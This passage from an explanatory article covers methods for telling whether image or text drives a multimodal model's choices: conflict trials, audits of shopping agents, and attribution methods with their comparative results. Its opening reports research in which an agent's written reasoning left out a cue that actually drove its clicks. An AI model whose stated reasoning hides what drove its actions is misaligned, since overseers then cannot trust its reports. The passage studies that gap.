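Yu and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between an agent's clicks and its reasoning. The green background raised GLM-4.1V-9B's click rate to 77%, but its reasoning mentioned the item in 40% of trials, about the same as before, according to the language model that checked. Someone reading only the reasoning would therefore have missed a very large effect. In at least 37% of trials, the agent clicked the item without mentioning it in its reasoning.

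A model's explanations can still suggest where to look for the cause of a failure. Among the explanations for failed price and rating tests, Allouah and colleagues found some in which the model described the products as identical, and others in which it recognised the best offer but dismissed it as a display error. The first kind suggests that the model failed to read the difference, and the second that it read the difference but didn't use it. An experimenter could check for a reading failure by asking the model to copy out the prices.

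### What an audit can certify

A randomised audit can support a causal claim about an average, such as "on this page, with this prompt, moving a product to the top row multiplies this model's odds of choosing it by 3.4". The average covers trials in which the features agree and trials in which they conflict, because randomisation produces both. It doesn't explain why the agent bought one particular stapler. The effect also may not hold for other layouts or for prices outside the tested range, and the mock store had no product pages to open.

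Showing that something doesn't influence an agent takes far more data than detecting a large influence. Suppose a buyer wants to know that the order of two products changes an agent's choice by no more than 2 percentage points. If the agent otherwise chooses each product about half the time, estimating the effect of order to within 2 points with 95% confidence requires about 4,800 independent trials in each order. A small audit could easily find no significant effect even if the true effect were 5 points.

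Any certificate also has to specify the exact model version. While Allouah and colleagues were working, Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, and the release clearly favoured the top one. With the same products on offer, one fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points, and a different office lamp became the most popular.

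A model's choices can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers repeated their trials in late September 2025, about two months after the first set. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had not changed significantly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row more strongly than before. Allouah and colleagues propose that developers or evaluators publish a "choice profile" for each release, listing its sensitivity to price, position and badges. Such a profile would need a date, and somebody would have to repeat the trials regularly, even between announced updates.

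## Comparison with attribution methods

An attribution method takes one output of a model and divides credit for it among the inputs, such as pixels, words or whole channels. It doesn't need a competing second answer, so an experimenter can apply it to a diagnosis or purchase that a model has already made. Most attribution methods still alter the input, and the meaning of the result depends largely on how they alter it.

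### Gradients and attention maps

Gradient times input measures how fast the output changes with each input value, and multiplies that slope by the value's distance from a baseline:

attribution of input j = (x_j − b_j) × (slope of the output with respect to x_j)

Here x_j is the input value and b_j is its baseline, often zero or an average. Suppose the log-odds of "red" are 3A + B, where the photograph supplies A = 2 and the sentence supplies B = 4. With baselines of zero, the attributions are 6 for the photograph and 4 for the sentence, which add up to the output of 10.

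Gradient attribution can fail when either cue alone is enough to produce the output. Suppose the output is A + B but can't exceed 1, and both A and B are 1. A tiny change in either has no effect, so both attributions are zero. Integrated gradients, a variant, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline, here A = B = 0, to the input. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each cue gets ½. That is more sensible than zero, but it still doesn't show which cue the model used.

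Attention maps use numbers the model already calculates. At each position in the input, an attention head draws on other positions with weights that add up to 1. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives each head an image score by averaging the attention that text positions pay to image positions. A head might take 60% of its information from the image, but later layers could discard that information. Attention weights also can't be negative, so they don't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

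*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.001 between how sharply a model's attention was focused and whether its answer was correct, contrary to the common assumption that focused attention indicates a correct answer. The models tested had 3 to 7 billion parameters. Attention still mattered, since masking the top 30% of image patches by attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points.

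### Deleting or swapping a channel

A more direct approach is to take a channel away and see how much accuracy falls. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, replaced it with the same channel from a randomly chosen test item. They repeated the swap five times per item and calculated

Perceptual Score = (accuracy with the right channel − accuracy with the swapped channel) / Z

If swapping the images lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 50%, the difference is 0.30. This difference is then divided by Z. To compare models on one task, Z is the model's accuracy before the swap, which gives 0.375. To compare tasks, Z is the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. On visual question answering, Gat and colleagues found that newer, more accurate models tended to rely less on the image than older ones.

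*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) criticises the score's dependence on correct answers. A model may answer wrongly because it misread a photograph. Swapping the photograph then doesn't lower accuracy on that item, even though the photograph determined the answer. The paper's other example is a model that judges whether a picture and a caption match. A mismatched pair usually remains mismatched after the picture is swapped, so the answer stays correct and the picture seems not to matter.

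Averaging can also hide an effect, because swaps within a class and swaps between classes push the score in opposite directions and can cancel (*SHAPE*, 2022). For example, if a model fails on a dim photograph of a red light, swapping in a sharp one might help it, while swapping in a photograph of a green light would mislead it.

### Shapley values by channel

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. A player's value is the average amount it adds over every order in which the players could join. With two channels there are only two orders. If v is the model's output with the named channels present, then

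image = ½[v(image) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(text)]

text = ½[v(text) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(image)]

The two values always add up to v(both) − v(none). The output can be the probability or log-odds of an answer, so the values can be computed without knowing whether the answer was correct.

MM-SHAP applies the same idea to small pieces of the input. It divides the text into word fragments and the image into patches, usually 16 of them. It then hides random sets of pieces, by blanking patches and replacing word fragments with a mask symbol, and records the output each time. From these records it estimates a Shapley value for every piece. The text's share is

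text share = sum of |text values| / (sum of |text values| + sum of |image values|)

An exact calculation for 40 pieces would take about a trillion runs of the model, so Parcalabescu and Frank sampled 81 of those runs. On captions with one altered phrase, the average text share was 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT, and 56 to 62% for four versions of ALBEF.

Summing absolute values can inflate a channel's total. Two patches with values of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel in the output but add 0.2 to the image's total. Sampling errors also add up instead of cancelling, so a channel with many pieces can get a substantial share even if the model ignores it. Parcalabescu and Frank reduced this risk by giving the image and text similar numbers of pieces.

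Different methods can rank the channels of one model differently. On visual question answering, LXMERT had a Perceptual Score of 32.5 for the image and 41.6 for the text, but MM-SHAP attributed almost equal shares of the model's output to each, with 51.5% for the text. LXMERT's accuracy fell to 31% when the image was deleted and to 8% when the question was deleted. The deletion result mostly reflects the task, because no model can reliably answer a question it hasn't received.

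### Separating out the interaction

Some outputs depend on the channels jointly. A question about the colour of a car is useless without the picture, and the picture doesn't say which fact the question asks for. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, criticise ordinary saliency maps for missing such effects. For two channels, the joint effect is

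interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(none)

Suppose the four outputs are v(none) = 0, v(image) = 0.4, v(text) = 0.6 and v(both) = 1.2. The interaction is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. Ordinary Shapley values give half of it to each channel, so the image gets 0.5 and the text gets 0.7. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) introduced InterSHAP, which keeps the interaction separate and assigns 0.4 to the image, 0.6 to the text and 0.2, or 17% of the total, to the interaction.

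In tests of the method on artificial data, a suitable rule had an interaction share of 0% when one channel held all the information and 99.7% when the answer depended on combining both channels.

EMAP, from Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, measures what the interaction does for accuracy. It runs the model on every text in a test set paired with every image, then replaces the output for text t and image i with

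average output for t over all images + average output for i over all texts − overall average

This is the closest approximation to the model in which each channel's contribution doesn't depend on the other. On one set of visual questions, replacing LXMERT with this approximation reduced accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%, so LXMERT needed the interaction between channels. On seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging a post's sentiment, removing the interaction usually lowered performance only slightly or not at all.

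### Two rules that masking can't tell apart

Return to the red traffic light and the sentence "the light is red". One model answers from the text if there is any, and otherwise from the image. Another answers from the image if there is one, and otherwise from the text. Let v be 1 when the answer is "red" and 0 otherwise, and assume that neither model says "red" with no input. Then for both models

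v(none) = 0 and v(image) = v(text) = v(both) = 1

The image and the text each have a Shapley value of ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. InterSHAP gives an interaction of −1 for both models. The minus sign indicates that the channels duplicate each other, but the value doesn't distinguish the models. Deleting one channel changes neither model's answer.

The experimenter can also fill a missing channel with content that supports "green" instead of leaving it empty. To calculate v(image), the experimenter keeps the red photograph and supplies the sentence "the light is green". The text-first model answers "green", so its v(image) is 0, while its v(text) is 1. For the image-first model, these values are reversed.

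| Calculation | Text-first model | Image-first model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deleting the image / the text | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Shapley value of image / text, missing channel left empty | ½ / ½ | ½ / ½ |
| Shapley value of image / text, missing channel supports "green" | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Answer to a red photograph with "the light is green" | green | red |

The second and third rows use the same Shapley formula but different replacements, and the one in the third row turns two of the four inputs into conflict trials. Swapping channels between test items has a similar effect. If half the items are red and half green, a random sentence is wrong half the time, so swapping sentences cuts the text-first model's accuracy from 100% to 50%, while swapping photographs leaves it unchanged.

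*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same four numbers for two identical AI models. Each model gets a Shapley value of ½, although either could replace the other. *MinShap* (2026) states more generally that an input that adds nothing once the others are known can still have a positive Shapley value.

An analyst who wants realistic inputs may fill a gap with whatever usually accompanies the remaining channel, but this can make the problem worse. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses the case where one feature is an exact copy of another, in which the two should have equal Shapley values under this approach. If photographs and sentences always agree, the analyst would fill in "the light is red" beside a photograph of a red light, and a model that uses only the sentence would answer "red". The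 photograph would get half the credit for an answer it could not affect.

### Tests in which the controlling channel was known

In August 2026, Hasić, Wang and colleagues compared attribution methods in *Which Modality Decides?*, using classifiers they had trained to depend on a single channel. Each input paired a picture of a coloured handwritten digit with a text record containing a number. The researchers chose the digit and the number independently. They trained one classifier to report the digit and another to report the number. Each consisted of Gemma-3-4B with a small trained network on top. The digit classifier was 95.4% accurate, and the number classifier was 100% accurate.

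The group then applied each method to 100 inputs per classifier and repeated the calculation with three random seeds. A hit means the method gave its largest share to the channel the classifier had learned to use. The table also includes KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random alterations, and two broader tools, EAGLE and MultiViz.

| Method | Hits, image-driven | Hits, text-driven | Mean image share, image-driven | Mean image share, text-driven |
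|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 94% | 12% | 84% | 77% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40% | 63% | 52% |
| MM-SHAP | 28% | 97% | 45% | 35% |
| EAGLE | 68% | 94% | 56% | 31% |
| MultiViz | 57% | 100% | 52% | 27% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% | 91% | 2% |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 100% | 100% | 88% | 5% |

MM-SHAP leaned towards text on both classifiers, so it would have looked nearly perfect if tested only on the text-driven one. Accumulated error in the absolute values could explain this lean, although the experiment didn't test that. Gradient times input leaned towards the image on both classifiers. Every method gave the image a larger share on the image-driven classifier than on the text-driven one, so the scores carried some information about which channel was in control. But a share of 60% doesn't show that a channel is in control unless we know what share the method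 gives that channel when it isn't.

The last row is the group's own method, which builds the replacement for each input. Image and text generators propose edits, and a search keeps those that change the classifier's answer. The researchers then run the four combinations of original and edited channels and separate the image, text and interaction effects, using the log-odds of the original answer as v. The two mixed combinations resemble conflict trials, although the search may edit only one channel. The search also guides text edits more strongly than image edits, which could affect how much credit each channel gets when changing either one would be enough to change the answer.

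This was an easy test of attribution. The digit and the number were independent, so the unused channel carried no information about the correct answer and the two-rule problem never arose. InterSHAP's perfect score therefore doesn't show that it could distinguish the text-first and image-first models. Each classifier also relied almost completely on one channel, and a method might do worse on a model that used both.

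The researchers also applied their method to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases. The average text share rose from 30% for the shortest case descriptions to 53% for the longest. This increase is plausible, but nobody knows the model's true shares, so the result can't confirm that the method is accurate.

### Attribution against direct intervention

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested attributions by intervening inside a model. They used positive and negative film reviews and GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder re-expressed the activity of one layer as 32,768 features, most of them inactive on any given review.

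The researchers trained classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from these features and calculated which features affected the classifiers' predictions. They then altered the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the log-odds of "wonderful" against "awful" as the next word.

For the non-linear classifier, three methods (Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times input) broadly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 across 116 features. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

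A second test used edits whose effect on sentiment was known. When the researchers added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, Shapley values scored 0.79 at identifying the features that had changed, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the score was 0.52, even though GPT-2's output still moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions.

An important weakness of the test is that the attributions explained the trained classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2. An accurate attribution would therefore look wrong if a feature was important to a classifier but not to GPT-2. The experiment also covers only one small model, one layer and one task, and it compares features within text rather than input channels.

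### The case against conflict trials

Conflict trials distinguish the text-first model from the image-first one, but not from the model imagined at the start, which reads the photograph and switches to the sentence when the two differ. The Shapley calculation with conflicting replacements can't distinguish the text-first model from that one either, because it gives both models 0 for the image and 1 for the text.

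If a model switches to a fallback when its cues conflict, a cue-conflict trial accurately describes the fallback but misdescribes how the model normally works. Such a fallback is possible, since the models that Hua and colleagues probed did register whether an image and its caption agreed. Researchers can test for it by making the conflict smaller, but only when the cues can differ by degrees.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) goes further and calls modality preference an artifact of the evaluation setup, because no single factor in its tests reliably predicted which channel a model would follow. Like the reversals between benchmarks described earlier, this is evidence against general labels such as "text-driven". It is weaker evidence against a result for a particular prompt and type of input, which is all a conflict trial measures.

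Masking has a fallback problem too. The text-first model uses the photograph only when there is no sentence, so its v(image) measures only its fallback behavior. The swaps in the Perceptual Score and the pairings in EMAP create mismatches, so they could trigger the same fallback as a deliberate conflict. Natural conflicts, such as outdated page code, have this problem as well. Gradients avoid it in principle because they measure the effect of tiny changes around the original input, but gradient times input did poorly in the test with known answers.

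Another objection is that conflict inputs are unusual. A photograph of a dog and the caption "a photo of a cat" are each ordinary, but they rarely appear together in training data. Masked inputs can be even more unusual, and a black square still counts as evidence for a model trained on pictures of dark rooms.

The choice of mask can change the result several-fold. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, studied networks that predict the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue images and gene activity. In one network, the interaction between the two channels accounted for 3.0% of the output when a missing channel was replaced with average values, 3.5% with values from other patients, and 12.1% with zeros. The researchers attribute the increase to the zeros creating inputs unlike any in the network's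 training data.

Attribution methods can even give credit to the stand-in for a missing input. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) compared five ways of handling missing data in models that predict dementia. He hid up to four costly types of test result, such as brain scans and spinal fluid measurements, from the models. Between 12 and 23% of the total attribution went to tests that the model had not received, rising to 28 to 45% when four were missing.

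Training a model on incomplete inputs can make gaps less unusual for it. In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on clips with missing stretches of text, sound or video, each marked by a learned signal. They calculated exact Shapley values from the eight possible combinations of channels. However, their usual procedure hid words only after a language model had processed the whole sentence, so the remaining positions could retain traces of the hidden words. Deleting the words beforehand lowered the accuracy score (macro-F1) from 0.639 to 0.607, which suggests that some of the supposedly missing evidence had still been available.

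*How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) replaces the model's internal activity for a single object in an image with the average over all image positions. This keeps the values in a normal range, but the average may still be a combination the model has never produced. No replacement is neutral, so an attribution that holds under several replacements deserves more confidence than one calculated with only one.

### Single decisions and evidence within a channel

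Attribution has two advantages that these objections don't affect. First, it can apply to a single real decision. A conflict trial needs an alternative that someone can construct, such as "green" instead of "red". For the tumour networks, it isn't clear what gene profile would contradict a tissue image, since the output is a risk score and each channel holds thousands of values. Swift and colleagues could still calculate each channel's contribution by running the network four times for each patient.

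Attribution can also search within a channel for evidence that nobody suspected. Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier to label chest X-ray studies as normal or abnormal, and marked 6% of the studies with a hospital code that revealed the label. The image's average share was 78% on inputs where the classifier followed the code, compared with 19% for text-dominated decisions without the code. The search's edits overlapped the code with a score of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, while the best of the other methods scored 0.15. In one example, removing the code changed the answer from "abnormal" to "normal", which is better evidence than a highlighted region alone.

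A conflict trial would reveal the same shortcut only if someone first thought to test the hospital code. But the search succeeded partly because the code was small, removable and nearly decisive, and evidence spread over a whole lung would be harder to isolate.

A highlighted region can also mislead a reader who expects it to cover the relevant object. *Where To Look?* (2026) traced which image positions affected the answers of several vision-language models and found that those with large effects were often away from the object in the question. A position may hold information gathered from elsewhere in the picture by the time the model uses it. A map that highlights the background may therefore correctly show where the information is stored, but it doesn't show that the model based its answer on the background.

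### Questions, access and cost

Which methods are possible often depends on how much access researchers have to the model. Gradients, attention maps and activation patching require access to its internals. Most Shapley calculations need answer probabilities, as does the log-odds rule of Barua and colleagues. The three-channel conflict test of Yan and colleagues needs only the options that models choose, so it works on any model that accepts the inputs.

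In the table, p is the number of pieces in an input and N is the number of items in a test set. The conflict trial takes six runs, one for each condition of the full design described at the start.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | How would a tiny change in each input value affect this output? | Model weights | One run forwards and one backwards |
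| Attention map | Which positions do the attention heads draw on? | Attention weights | One run |
| Perceptual Score | How much accuracy depends on having the right content in a channel? | Answers and a labelled test set | About five extra runs per item for each channel |
| MM-SHAP | How do the effects of hiding small pieces divide between the channels? | Output scores and a way to hide pieces | 2p + 1 runs, or 2 to 15 seconds per image and caption in the original tests |
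| EMAP | How much accuracy depends on the interaction? | Output scores and a labelled test set | N² runs |
| InterSHAP | What does each channel add to a chosen replacement, separately and jointly? | Output scores and a replacement for each channel | Four runs for two channels, eight for three |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | Which edits change this answer, and which channel accounts for the change? | Answer probabilities and trained image and text generators | 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU |
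| Conflict trial | Which channel does the output follow when the two disagree? | Answers, or answer probabilities for log-odds | Six runs with all controls, plus the work of constructing the alternative |
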